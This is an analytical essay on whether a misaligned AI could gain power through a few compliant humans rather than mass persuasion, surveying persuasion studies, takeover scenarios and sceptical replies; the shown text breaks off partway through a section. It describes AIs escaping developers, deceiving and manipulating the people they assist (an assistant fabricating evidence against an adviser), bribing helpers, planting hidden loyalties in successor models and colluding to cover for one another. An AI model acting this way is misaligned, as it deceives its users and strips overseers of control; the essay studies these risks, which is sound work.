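# Whether an AI could gain power through a few compliant people, without persuading the many

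## The question and where it comes from

People who fear that artificial intelligence could take power from humans disagree with their critics about how much an AI could achieve by talking. The critics argue that words cannot make most people act against their own interests, so an AI that can only talk will not get far, however clever it is. Those who fear a takeover reply that the AI would not need to persuade most people. A burglar with an accomplice on the night shift doesn't need to win over the other staff, and fraudsters make a living from the few people who believe them.

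The dispute is mostly about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question from what it could do. Much of the reasoning also applies to an AI that follows a criminal's orders.

### Why an AI would need anyone's help

An AI without a body cannot plug in a server or culture a virus itself. To change anything in the physical world, it needs people who will act for it, machines it can operate, or money to pay for either. Each of these can lead to the others, since money can hire people and people can give the AI access to machines. Talking matters because an AI that owns and controls nothing may still have someone to talk to.

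Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI will end in catastrophe, partly because it depends on physical things. In a 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, the host Rob Wiblin asked him whether an AI might guide ten biology graduate students to a deadly virus. Caplan answered that ideas are only one input among many, and that even if they cost nothing, somebody would still have to find the laboratory and the materials. If he is right, what an AI can do depends heavily on whether it can get people to supply what it lacks.

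Caplan thinks that route is limited too. When Wiblin granted that there are limits to how much even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people, Caplan agreed and said he was confident that no intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself".

The general form of this idea is the persuasion ceiling, a claimed limit on how far any persuader, however intelligent, can move a typical person. On this view, more intelligence produces better arguments, but past some point better arguments no longer persuade people any further. Like Caplan, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues for this view, saying in 80,000 Hours' interview compilation *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* that even a superhuman AI would not be that persuasive.

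The few-people argument is the reply that an AI could gain dangerous power through a small number of compliant people, however limited its ability to persuade everyone else. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, first argues that an AI could gather a large following and then asks whether it would even need "vast hordes, at first". Its first candidates for persuasion are the heads of AI companies, who are very few and control a great deal.

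The two positions can both be true, because the ceiling is a claim about the typical person, while the few-people argument is about exceptions. Caplan's example is also about as hard for the persuader as it could be, since it allows only ten words to get one named person to agree to the most extreme request there is. A fraudster can talk for weeks, asks for much less, and doesn't need any particular person to say yes.

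### Three things that go by the name of persuasion

Much confusion comes from using one word for three different things an AI might do: change many minds slightly, change a few minds greatly, or get someone to act without changing their mind at all.

Researchers have mostly measured small changes in many people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. In later work, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved people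 by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and ordinary online workers by 4.7.

"Slightly" could mislead here, because 13 points can carry a person across the middle of the scale. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% after talking to the various human groups. That difference would matter a great deal in a referendum, but it does not look like the start of mind control. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, with no sign of an irresistible phrase.

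Changing a few minds greatly means producing converts and devotees, people who rearrange their lives around a cause or a companion. Averages are a poor measure of this. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases where people develop delusions while using a chatbot and act out of character. If one person in ten thousand were open to that kind of influence, an experiment with a few thousand participants would probably not include one, and fifteen minutes would be too short to identify anyone it did include. The average shift on a policy question could therefore be small or zero even in a population with many future devotees.

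People can also be led to act without any change in their loyalties or opinions. Suppose a clerk receives a message that seems to come from her company's IT staff, asking her to confirm her password, and she does. Her only new belief is a false one about who sent the message, and she complies because she normally does what the IT staff ask. Nobody presented her with an argument, so she had nothing to resist. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving people instead of breaking its software.

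The clerk has also become an insider, someone with legitimate access who uses it for an outsider, knowingly or not. A technician who sells his password is an insider too, and he need not have changed his mind about anything, because he already wanted money. Political movements may similarly recruit opportunists by offering them something, without changing their beliefs. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay, argues that a misaligned AI without a direct route to physical takeover would build a following. It predicts that the followers would range from true believers to opportunists, as they have in past ideological takeovers.

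*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI could deceive someone who already trusts it, and rejects the picture of the AI as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. In its main example, a busy politician's AI assistant gives excellent advice for a long time, then supplies false evidence that a trusted adviser is disloyal. The politician still wants the same career and the same policies, and has good reason to believe a source that has usually been right. The essay does not assume that such an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and suggests that it probably would not need to.

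Some experimental evidence supports treating changes in opinion separately from changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for shifting opinion, but in the second study it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tried. The gains in signing came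 mainly from people who already sympathised with the petition.

This evidence applies only indirectly to the clerk. The correlations rest on 15 experimental conditions in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. The researchers paid people to take part, signing required very little of them, and they knew what they were signing. The result still shows that an experiment on opinions can be a poor guide to what people will do, and that getting someone to act can mean finding a person who is already willing.

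The few-people argument rests on the devotees and on cases where people act without being converted. It depends little on the finding that AI can shift average opinion by 13 points, and would be only slightly weaker if the figure were two. The persuasion ceiling applies most directly to conversion. It matters much less in the clerk's case, because she never found herself arguing against anything.

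### A thousand phone calls

Four quantities recur in the dispute, and a phone fraud illustrates them. Suppose a man calls a thousand people, says he is from their bank, and asks each to read out a security code. The figures that follow are invented.

The number of people approached, N, is a thousand. Ten of them read out the code, so the compliance rate, p, is 1%. Those ten are the susceptible minority for this request, the small share who will do what most people refuse or ignore. Different people would probably comply with a different request. Seven of the ten have almost nothing in their accounts and three have savings, so the useful-position share, q, is 30%. This is the share of compliant people who hold access, money or authority that serves the plan. Twenty of the thousand hang up and ring the real bank, so the report rate, r, is 2%. This is the share of people approached who alert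 someone able to respond.

The caller ends the day with three accounts to rob. The 970 people who neither complied nor complained cost him some time and nothing else, and they are the people whom the persuasion ceiling describes best. The twenty who rang the bank are a real threat to him. A second thousand calls should bring about three more accounts and about twenty more warnings, unless the bank has already acted on the first twenty. Making more calls raises the takings and the danger together. (The formulas, and what happens to them at much larger scales, need a fuller treatment.)

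The length of the working day limits N for a human caller. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their paper on expert persuaders, mention scams among the activities that a shortage of human workers has held back, and an AI that can hold many conversations at once removes much of that limit. But an AI might still not get whatever it liked by asking enough people. A fraudster can dial at random because most households have some money. Very few people can release a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory or change the controls on a company's most valuable system. Random dialling would almost never reach them, so a plan that depends on such people has to start by choosing targets with a high q, which leaves fewer people to ask. If only one person has the necessary access, N is one, and the plan depends on Caplan's question of whether words can move that particular person.

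However, a single act by a well-placed person may be worth more than thousands of small thefts. Leverage is what a compliant person's act yields compared with the effort of winning that person over. The few-people argument requires high leverage in at least some cases, because otherwise rare compliance would add up only to many petty crimes.

### Money, access, disruption and lasting control

"Power", like "persuasion", is ambiguous, and people on both sides use it to mean at least four things. The simplest is money that the AI or its helpers can spend. Another is access, the ability to enter and use things closed to outsiders, such as an email account, a company network or a building. A third is disruption, the ability to stop something working, whether or not one could run it. For example, someone who can shut down a hospital's computers has frightening power over the hospital but can't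 use that power to treat patients.

Lasting control means continuing to decide what happens after other people have noticed and begun to object. Banks freeze accounts, administrators reset passwords, and engineers restore systems from backups. These responses are often slow and sometimes fail, but an intruder who wants to stay in control has to keep overcoming them. Most people who commit successful frauds and intrusions never have to do this, because they want to take something and leave.

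The dispute is about how far the first three kinds of power lead to the fourth. Sceptics can concede a lot about the first three without accepting that they lead to the fourth. When Wiblin asked Caplan to imagine a decade in which attackers had the upper hand over defenders in computer security, Caplan said that it would worry him, because society depends so heavily on computers, and that starvation would probably follow. He was talking about hacking, so he could say this without changing his view of what words can do. But he found it hard to believe that a single breach could bring down a whole society, since he could think of no case in history where one small mistake had done so.

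*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a related objection from an acquaintance of its author, who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, opportunities to seize power do not go unclaimed, and people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. The essay answers that Lenin and Bonaparte seized power anyway.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, argues that most of the extreme takeover scenarios require an AI that no longer needs humans at all, and that until then people keep some leverage over it. The newsletter summarises an exchange on when AI systems might run their own mines, factories and chip plants without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the research organisation METR, thought this could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10%,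 and his median estimate was fifty years.

If Lee is closer to the truth, an AI that held stolen money, or even whole networks, would still depend on very large numbers of workers for decades, because a few accomplices cannot staff a chip plant. But most employees work for owners they have never met. How much the workers would have to know, and whether they would stop working once they knew it, matters at least as much as how many of them an AI could persuade.

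## The case that a few people are enough

The argument that a few people are enough comes in two versions, and the same writers often use both. One is that an AI able to ask enough people will always find someone who says yes. The other is that a handful of well-placed people can do more for an AI than a crowd. An AI taking the first approach might look for any laboratory technician willing to do an odd job for cash, while one taking the second would want the head of the laboratory.

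### Any willing stranger

The best-known scenario needs only one helper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do it. The system gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. That person never learns that an AGI is behind the request. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds the machines that kill everyone.

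The helper doesn't have to like the AI or know that it exists, and if he turns the job down, the AI can offer it to somebody else. Almost all the difficulty lies in designing the proteins. The scenario is therefore a poor test of the few-people argument, because its success depends on whether this kind of nanotechnology is possible, and if it is, one helper is enough.

In an older essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky made a claim that is harder to defend. He answered the suggestion that developers could keep a dangerous AI isolated inside a computer by saying that "Humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would persuade its keeper to let it out. That would be harder than persuading the man with the beaker, who could be almost anyone and has not been warned, because the keeper is one particular person who knows what he is talking to and why he should refuse.

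In *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, is "very optimistic" that an informed keeper would resist an AI's persuasion, and he offers $1,000 to anyone who can convince him otherwise. But he accepts that an AI could be dangerous by persuading a stranger, and he thinks the question about the keeper hardly matters, since a real system would pretend to be human and talk to somebody else over the internet.

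Ricón asks how dangerous an AI would be without science-fiction abilities. He assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI cannot keep redesigning itself to become smarter, and that it manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. The AI still has speed, memory and skill at planning, and he compares it to Google if all the staff were telepathic, forgot nothing and thought a hundred times faster. He also assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the system a hostile goal, so he discusses what such an AI could do but says little about how likely it is.

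In one of his sketches, the AI sets up a company under a stolen identity and hires an assistant to do anything that must be done in person. The assistant never meets the founder, who is supposedly a reclusive engineer with inherited money and a wish to build robots. The AI also invents colleagues who chat on the company's messaging system, so the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done.

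Plenty of people would take a properly paid job with an employer they had met only online, so the compliance rate could be high even if nobody at this company were unusually gullible. But Ricón expects that someone would eventually notice a factory staffed by humanlike robots, if only because the human employees would talk about their exciting jobs. He is also unsure that anyone, however clever, could engineer good robots without trial and error and experts on site.

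Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the helpers a more specific purpose. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) describes AIs that are no more capable than skilled humans but extremely numerous, and assumes for the sake of argument that they work together against us. People can switch off the servers these AIs run on, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers, do research and build equipment without anyone shutting them down.

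The AIs might recruit human allies by deceit or blackmail, or by sincerely promising that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better. They would give the allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property. Karnofsky thinks the authorities would find this hard to detect, because humans would own everything on paper.

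In this scenario, the allies mainly put their names on leases and bank accounts, and a few names could cover a lot of property. The AI copies do the research and earn the money. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His scenario shows how a large population of already capable AIs might use a few people, but it is less informative about a single AI that starts with nothing.

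Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect AIs to begin by paying individuals to act for them, or by stealing people's secrets and blackmailing them, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that built it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, copies of Sable befriend isolated individuals, run social media accounts through human proxies, swindle vulnerable people and earn wages as remote freelancers, using generated video for the job interviews. Sable also bribes researchers, gives criminal gangs better tools, and keeps advanced robots in a remote barn with the help of a human intermediary.

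Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses. In an online note to the book, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. The number of options matters, because closing one may achieve little if twenty others are open. But we can't tell from a list of twenty schemes how likely any of them is to work, and most depend on several steps all succeeding.

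The book offers one real case, an AI called Truth Terminal that had an account on X. It asked its audience for money to hire a server, and by the book's account donations left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. But according to Stein, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, it became a millionaire inadvertently, when cryptocurrency traders created a token based on its posts. That weakens the case, because it looks more like speculation than like donors being persuaded. Andy Ayrey, who made the chatbot, also holds the money on its behalf, so it can spend only what a human agrees to spend. Still, strangers did enrich an AI that had little to offer them except its posts.

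### The right person

The argument from position starts from the fact that some people can already do what an AI would otherwise need thousands of helpers to do. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* singles out the heads of AI companies, for both their power and their character. These companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so a captured company could slip spyware into other people's software. Nearly a billion people also talk to the companies' chatbots, and the AI could use those conversations to look for ordinary helpers.

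The author expects these executives to be easier to win over than most people because of their character. Someone who thought AI would end in disaster would be unlikely to run an AI company, and people tend to think well of what they have helped to make. The author also names the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and guesses at their personal weaknesses, which is the least convincing part. A general bias towards optimism might lead an executive to release a model too early, but acting as the model's agent is a much bigger step, particularly for someone whose staff includes people hired to look for signs of that.

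The essay proposes a portfolio of human proxies rather than relying on one executive. These would be ambitious people whom the AI would help to gain power in the hope of sharing in it. Most people who want to rule a country never come close, and much depends on luck, so an AI could back many of them at once, drop those who got nowhere and put more effort into the rest. This applies the logic of the numbers version to candidates for high office, where one success could make up for all the failures.

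*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that already works for powerful people, so it doesn't need to seek them out. In the essay's example, a politician's AI assistant turns him against a loyal adviser. The politician has reasons to believe the assistant. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. This time the warning also seems to have independent support. His chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is rarely at work, a think tank's report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents send angry emails. The assistant, or another copy of the same AI, has helped shape much of this material. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the assistant gives him a weak one.

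He could protect himself by checking everything, but that takes time. The essay argues that officials who distrust a very capable assistant will work more slowly than rivals who trust theirs, and will lose out to them. It also notes that governments are quickly adopting these systems. In January 2026, for instance, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

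This is the best explanation in either version of why an intelligent, suspicious person might do what an AI wants. But it assumes a great deal. The AIs outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, they cooperate in the deception, and nobody has taken precautions. The essay suggests several precautions, such as letting AIs with conflicting goals expose each other's lies and denying copies of the same AI a large shared memory. If the politician's chief of staff had used a different assistant, with no reason to protect the first, the adviser might have kept his job.

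Someone who wins over a president or a general still needs other people to carry out that leader's orders. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this dependence. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, a coup would no longer need many human supporters, and strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force.

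The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly replace staff with AI systems that put the leaders' orders above everything else. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons. Or an AI company's chief executive might, without anyone else needing to know, have the company's systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into the one after, until armies were using machines that were secretly loyal to him.

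The plotters in Forethought's report are human, and the danger it describes does not depend on misaligned AI. But the report allows that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AIs took power for themselves. The leader would have unwittingly helped them by spending years placing their copies in the army and the civil service, believing they were loyal to him.

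All this is some way off, because it requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and much of it also requires governments and armies to have handed important work to AI. Once machines can do the jobs of soldiers and officials, an AI needs few accomplices because it needs few people at all. Until then, its accomplices must get large numbers of others to go along with them.

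### The argument as premises

Writers in this camp mostly tell stories, which makes it hard to see what a critic would have to deny. Put as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some people will do what most people would refuse to do.
2. An AI can find these people cheaply.
3. What they do for it yields money, access or authority.
4. The AI can use those gains to win larger ones.
5. Nobody stops the process in time.

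If all five premises hold, an AI that wanted dangerous power could get it without persuading most people. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. But they are not independent. Money makes it easier to find more helpers, which favours the argument, but each new helper might talk, which counts against it.

Hardly anyone disputes that some people comply. Phishing tests and records of romance fraud show how many do, and with what sort of request. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that AI agents have already persuaded people to give them a lot of money and have organised events, although they are "not good at it". The version of the case that relies on people in positions of authority needs something much stronger, because it requires those particular people to comply.

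An AI could easily find compliant people if many copies of it could search at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes each copy as working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow it down. For recruitment, the number of copies matters more than their speed, because even a fast copy must wait for a person to reply.

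Ricón replies to Karnofsky that such estimates can mislead, and gives the language model GPT-3 as an example. GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes of memory. Its developers supposedly trained it on 1,024 processors with up to 32 gigabytes each, or roughly 33,000 gigabytes in all, which is enough for about 90 copies. A calculation from processing speed alone would have suggested about 100,000. Even with the hundredfold efficiency improvement Ricón would allow, the total is far below hundreds of millions. But a single loaded copy can carry on many conversations at once, as commercial chatbots do, so his figure is a poor guide to how many people an AI could approach, and the bigger uncertainty is how many of them would report it.

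Whether compliant people are useful depends on who they are. Intrusions that began with one deceived employee are the best evidence that an unimportant person can give access to important systems, and cases of bribed insiders give some idea of what it costs to get that access from someone who provides it knowingly. North Korea's thefts show how much money an organised group can raise by deception. The position version is stronger on this point because its targets are valuable by definition.

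The stories move fastest when small gains turn into large ones. Karnofsky's headquarters earns money, buys more computers and builds factories, until it has enough weapons and allies to make humans hesitate to attack it. Money doesn't usually turn into power so smoothly. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* compares two rocket companies, Blue Origin and SpaceX. Blue Origin started two years earlier, had much more money for most of its history and employs almost as many people, yet SpaceX is far ahead because outstanding talent is surprisingly hard to buy. An AI might avoid that particular limit by supplying the talent itself and hiring people only for physical work.

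However, an AI would need many people's labour for a long time. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* asks how many people a given population of AIs would need to sustain it. A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly asks what an AI that could persuade anyone but couldn't run civilisation would do with its power. Another reader answers that it would convince everyone that the problem of controlling AI was solved, speed up robot production and then take over. That may be a good plan, but it requires convincing everyone, which the argument that a few people are enough was supposed to make unnecessary. The record of what people have gained through money and access is a better guide than either comment.

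Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough for people to stop the AI, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could fail for years and then get its opportunity, as Lenin did when war came. But an AI's opponents, unlike Lenin's, could delete it or retrain it to want something else. An AI that fails in public may also lose its servers and helpers, and its developers may change the next version. Backing many proxies at once makes it more likely that one will confess. The most important evidence here is how quickly defenders notice failed attempts, how they respond, and whether helpers can work on a plan without understanding it.

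The numbers version is strongest in showing that some people will comply and are easy to find, while the position version is stronger on what those people can deliver. The strongest case combines the two, as several of these writers do. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit ordinary allies first and then use threats to control political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. The ordinary helpers would then only have to provide the money or secrets the AI needs to reach someone powerful, rather than bring down a government themselves.

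### Whether persuasive skill matters

People who think a few helpers would be enough disagree about how persuasive the AI must be. Ricón thinks it could be dangerous with only a con artist's skill, and he doubts that much more is possible. He points out that marketing and sales reward anyone who finds a better way to influence people, yet they have produced no technique that works astonishingly well. Targeted advertising rarely sells people something they weren't already close to wanting. He offered $50 for any manipulation technique that surprised him.

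*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a scenario that requires more persuasive skill, because the AI has to win the devotion of a chief executive. According to the essay, this would take only a modest improvement on what existing chatbots already do to some of their users. One reader doubts that the improvement will come soon, because evolution shaped humans to persuade one another but not to do mathematics. Machines may therefore overtake us at persuasion much later than at mathematics.

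Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems in *AGI Ruin* is consistent with both views. One is an AI that can treat people as "manipulable machinery", which would be dangerous if it could exchange messages with anyone at all. Another designs nanotechnology and pays somebody to assemble the ingredients, for which it needs money and an ordinary request by email.

The essay about the politician goes furthest in suggesting that an AI would not need persuasive skill. Its author, who has run role-playing exercises about a future with very powerful AI, believes most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be. An assistant that people already trust may not need to lie if it can mention only the evidence that suits it.

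If this is right, a low ceiling on persuasion offers little reassurance. But trust has limits too. The AI needs time to earn it and must give good advice in the meantime. Trust also doesn't extend to every request. The politician might dismiss an adviser on his assistant's word, because politicians do sometimes have disloyal advisers, but still refuse if it told him to arrest the opposition. To get him to go that far, the AI would have to lead him through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable, or else persuade him despite his reluctance.

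## The case that a few people are not enough

People who doubt the few-people argument mostly accept that an AI could find somebody willing to help it, but they doubt that this help would achieve much. They have at least five separate reasons, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

### Power already has competitors

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mentions an acquaintance who believed in an "efficient market for power", an idea borrowed from finance. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody can count on making easy money. Politics may work the same way. If a newcomer could reliably take over a party or a country with a simple trick, ambitious people would already have used it, and everyone else would have learned to watch for it.

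The essay's author responds by pointing to dictators. Other people limited what dictators could do, but Stalin still got his atomic bomb, and an AI that wanted a ruler to build power stations and factories for it might not need more control than that. The author also argues that such men were not merely lucky, since Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and this kind of ambition is much more common among dictators than in the general population.

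This answer is weaker than it looks because it considers only people who succeeded. Some investors get rich by luck even in an efficient market, and plenty of failed revolutionaries were ambitious and wrote down their plans. An AI would need either a method that works predictably or enough attempts that one eventually succeeds. A better reply is that investors who beat the market year after year often know something others don't, and an AI talking with millions of people would also know a great deal that others don't.

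However, it might not be the only AI doing this. A reader of the essay expects that if AI makes persuasion easier for everybody, more people will compete for power, and power will end up more evenly spread. A misaligned AI would then have many rivals, including AIs working for people who wanted to stop it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a different danger in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In the scenario he considers most likely to end in catastrophe, people have put AI systems to work almost everywhere, and many of them turn against humans at about the same time. The rival systems that were supposed to keep a misaligned AI in check would then be on its side. The danger therefore depends largely on whether AI systems from different companies would expose one another or cover for one another. Researchers can test this by showing one system evidence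 of another's misconduct, although a system that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

### Prisoners rarely talk their way out

Prisoners are about as intelligent as their guards, have years to study them and badly want to leave. Guards get bored and break rules. Even so, very few prisoners get out by persuading someone to open the door. If ordinary prisons can hold people, a developer should be able to hold an AI that is as persuasive as a person.

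In the AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, by text alone, to release him. He won some of these games, and those who think a few compliant people would be enough sometimes cite them. But the volunteers had much less reason to refuse than a real keeper would, because they knew that they were talking to Yudkowsky and that nobody would die if they gave in.

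An AI that has only words also has little to trade. Much everyday persuasion involves offering something in return, as when an employer offers a salary or a car dealer offers a drive in a fast car. Greater intelligence may not make up for this lack, just as a chess program far stronger than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

The best reply is that a prisoner needs only one member of staff to escape. In 2015 two murderers escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State, with tools smuggled in by an employee they had befriended in the prison's tailor shop. But the escape also supports the view that a few people are not enough, because her help didn't keep them free. About three weeks later police had shot one dead and caught the other. An escaped AI might be harder to recapture, since it could copy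 itself.

Prisons also work because they restrict whom prisoners can talk to, whereas AI companies want as many people as possible to talk to their systems and connect those systems to the internet. The comparison is therefore a better argument for confining a dangerous AI than for expecting an unconfined one to fail. Counting the staff whom prisoners have corrupted in any way would help show how often guards give in, because a prisoner is far more likely to ask for a phone or drugs than for help escaping.

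### Advisers influence rulers without ruling them

A reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, the essay about a politician whose AI assistant turns him against a loyal adviser, objected that politicians already take advice from people with aims of their own. Technical experts tend to exaggerate the threats their field studies, and some let their politics influence their advice. Politicians trust them too much or too little, and sometimes govern worse as a result, but democracies have survived this. The reader also expects developers to control what their systems tell people on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

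The essay's author replied that an AI would be the politician's assistant as well as his adviser. It would summarise his documents and conversations, and so decide much of what he saw. A human expert has trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and each of them still has to judge whether the expert is right and what he stands to gain. An AI would do part of that judging for them.

The reader also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. The author had no particular guess, but thought that many individually harmless decisions might together be disastrous. That is possible but very hard to test, since any single piece of bad advice would look like the kind governments already survive.

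The author and the reader turned out to be imagining different AIs. The author meant AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, while the reader usually thinks about somewhat weaker ones. The reader agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger kind on every question of strategy, though "persuasion" seemed the wrong word for it. The remaining objection is that politicians can live with biased advisers as long as they can follow the arguments, if necessary with help from other advisers who disagree, and as long as the obvious default choice isn't disastrous.

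Another reader raised a British case which suggests that officials don't always meet this condition even now. Police banned an Israeli football team's supporters from a match, and their evidence included an earlier visit by the team to the UK, which an AI had made up. Whoever checked the evidence before the ban missed the error. Other people found it afterwards, and the local police chief resigned. An AI that meant to deceive the police would probably have made up something harder to check.

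Researchers could settle some of this by planting errors in an assistant's advice and measuring how often officials catch them, then repeating the test with an assistant that is otherwise more reliable. If officials catch fewer errors as the advice improves, the comparison with human experts will become less reassuring every year.

### The stories skip the hard steps

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects AI to need human workers for decades, has long doubted stories about an AI takeover. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised five reasons he had given in Vox for not fearing one, the first being that genuine intelligence requires more than raw computing power. Lee stresses knowledge and relationships that an AI would lack. Much of what a company knows is scattered among its employees, and some of it they couldn't put into words. An AI could ask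 them, but if several people at one firm began getting strangely specific questions from a stranger, the firm would probably work out why and tell its staff to stop answering. Lee also thinks that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the person talking to them, preferably face to face, and an AI would start with no friends who trust it.

He finds Karnofsky's scenario least convincing where the AIs build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Even if they had a trillion dollars and could do the mental work of a million people, they would need large factories. In most rich countries these require permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would wonder what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote island might be more private, but the AIs would have to build a port and an airport before the factories, and someone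 would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of rifles, but not the larger weapons needed for a world war.

Building advanced weapons also takes years. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A brilliant designer could save some of that time by making fewer mistakes, but suppliers would still have to deliver parts and engineers would still have to test them.

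If an AI used a human front man, as in many of the stories, his followers would be loyal to him, so the AI would depend on him to keep them. If he changed his mind or decided to rule for himself, the AI might have to start again.

A participant in a discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom, goes further, arguing that an AI could conquer the world only if it were close to the best at many things, including engineering and running large organisations, and that this is very unlikely because hardly any human is. This seems the weakest form of the objection, because people specialise for want of more than one lifetime to learn in, and language models already know about more subjects than any person does. Another participant pointed out that companies will want AIs that can run a multinational corporation, which takes many of the same skills as taking control over people.

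Some people who fear a takeover have tried to offer more than stories. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it above 10%. But nearly all the steps Lee finds missing fall under one premise, that some misaligned systems would gain enough power to disempower humanity.

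A more direct reply is that the AI may not have to start from nothing. In Christiano's scenario it already does much of the world's work, so it wouldn't need a permit for a factory it was already running. Staff in some warehouses already pick and pack whatever the software tells them, and would have no reason to question an extra parcel.

Lee agrees that an AI in charge of everything would be dangerous, and concludes that people should keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. People may not do this. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming central to how critical infrastructure in the United States works, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This trend makes Lee's remedy harder to carry out, but it adds little support to the argument that a few people are enough, because an AI that already ran the power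 grid would have little need for a few compliant people.

For stories in which the AI starts with a few helpers, someone could write down how long each step would take and how many people would see it. Engineers, bankers and police officers could then say which steps they found believable. The writers mostly haven't done this, and until someone does, Lee's complaint seems fair for both derivative and original stories.

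### A deceived employee can only do so much

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable, but think people can limit how much power it gets. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticize tests of persuasion for requiring very little sacrifice from participants. In one evaluation, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without an AI persuading them.

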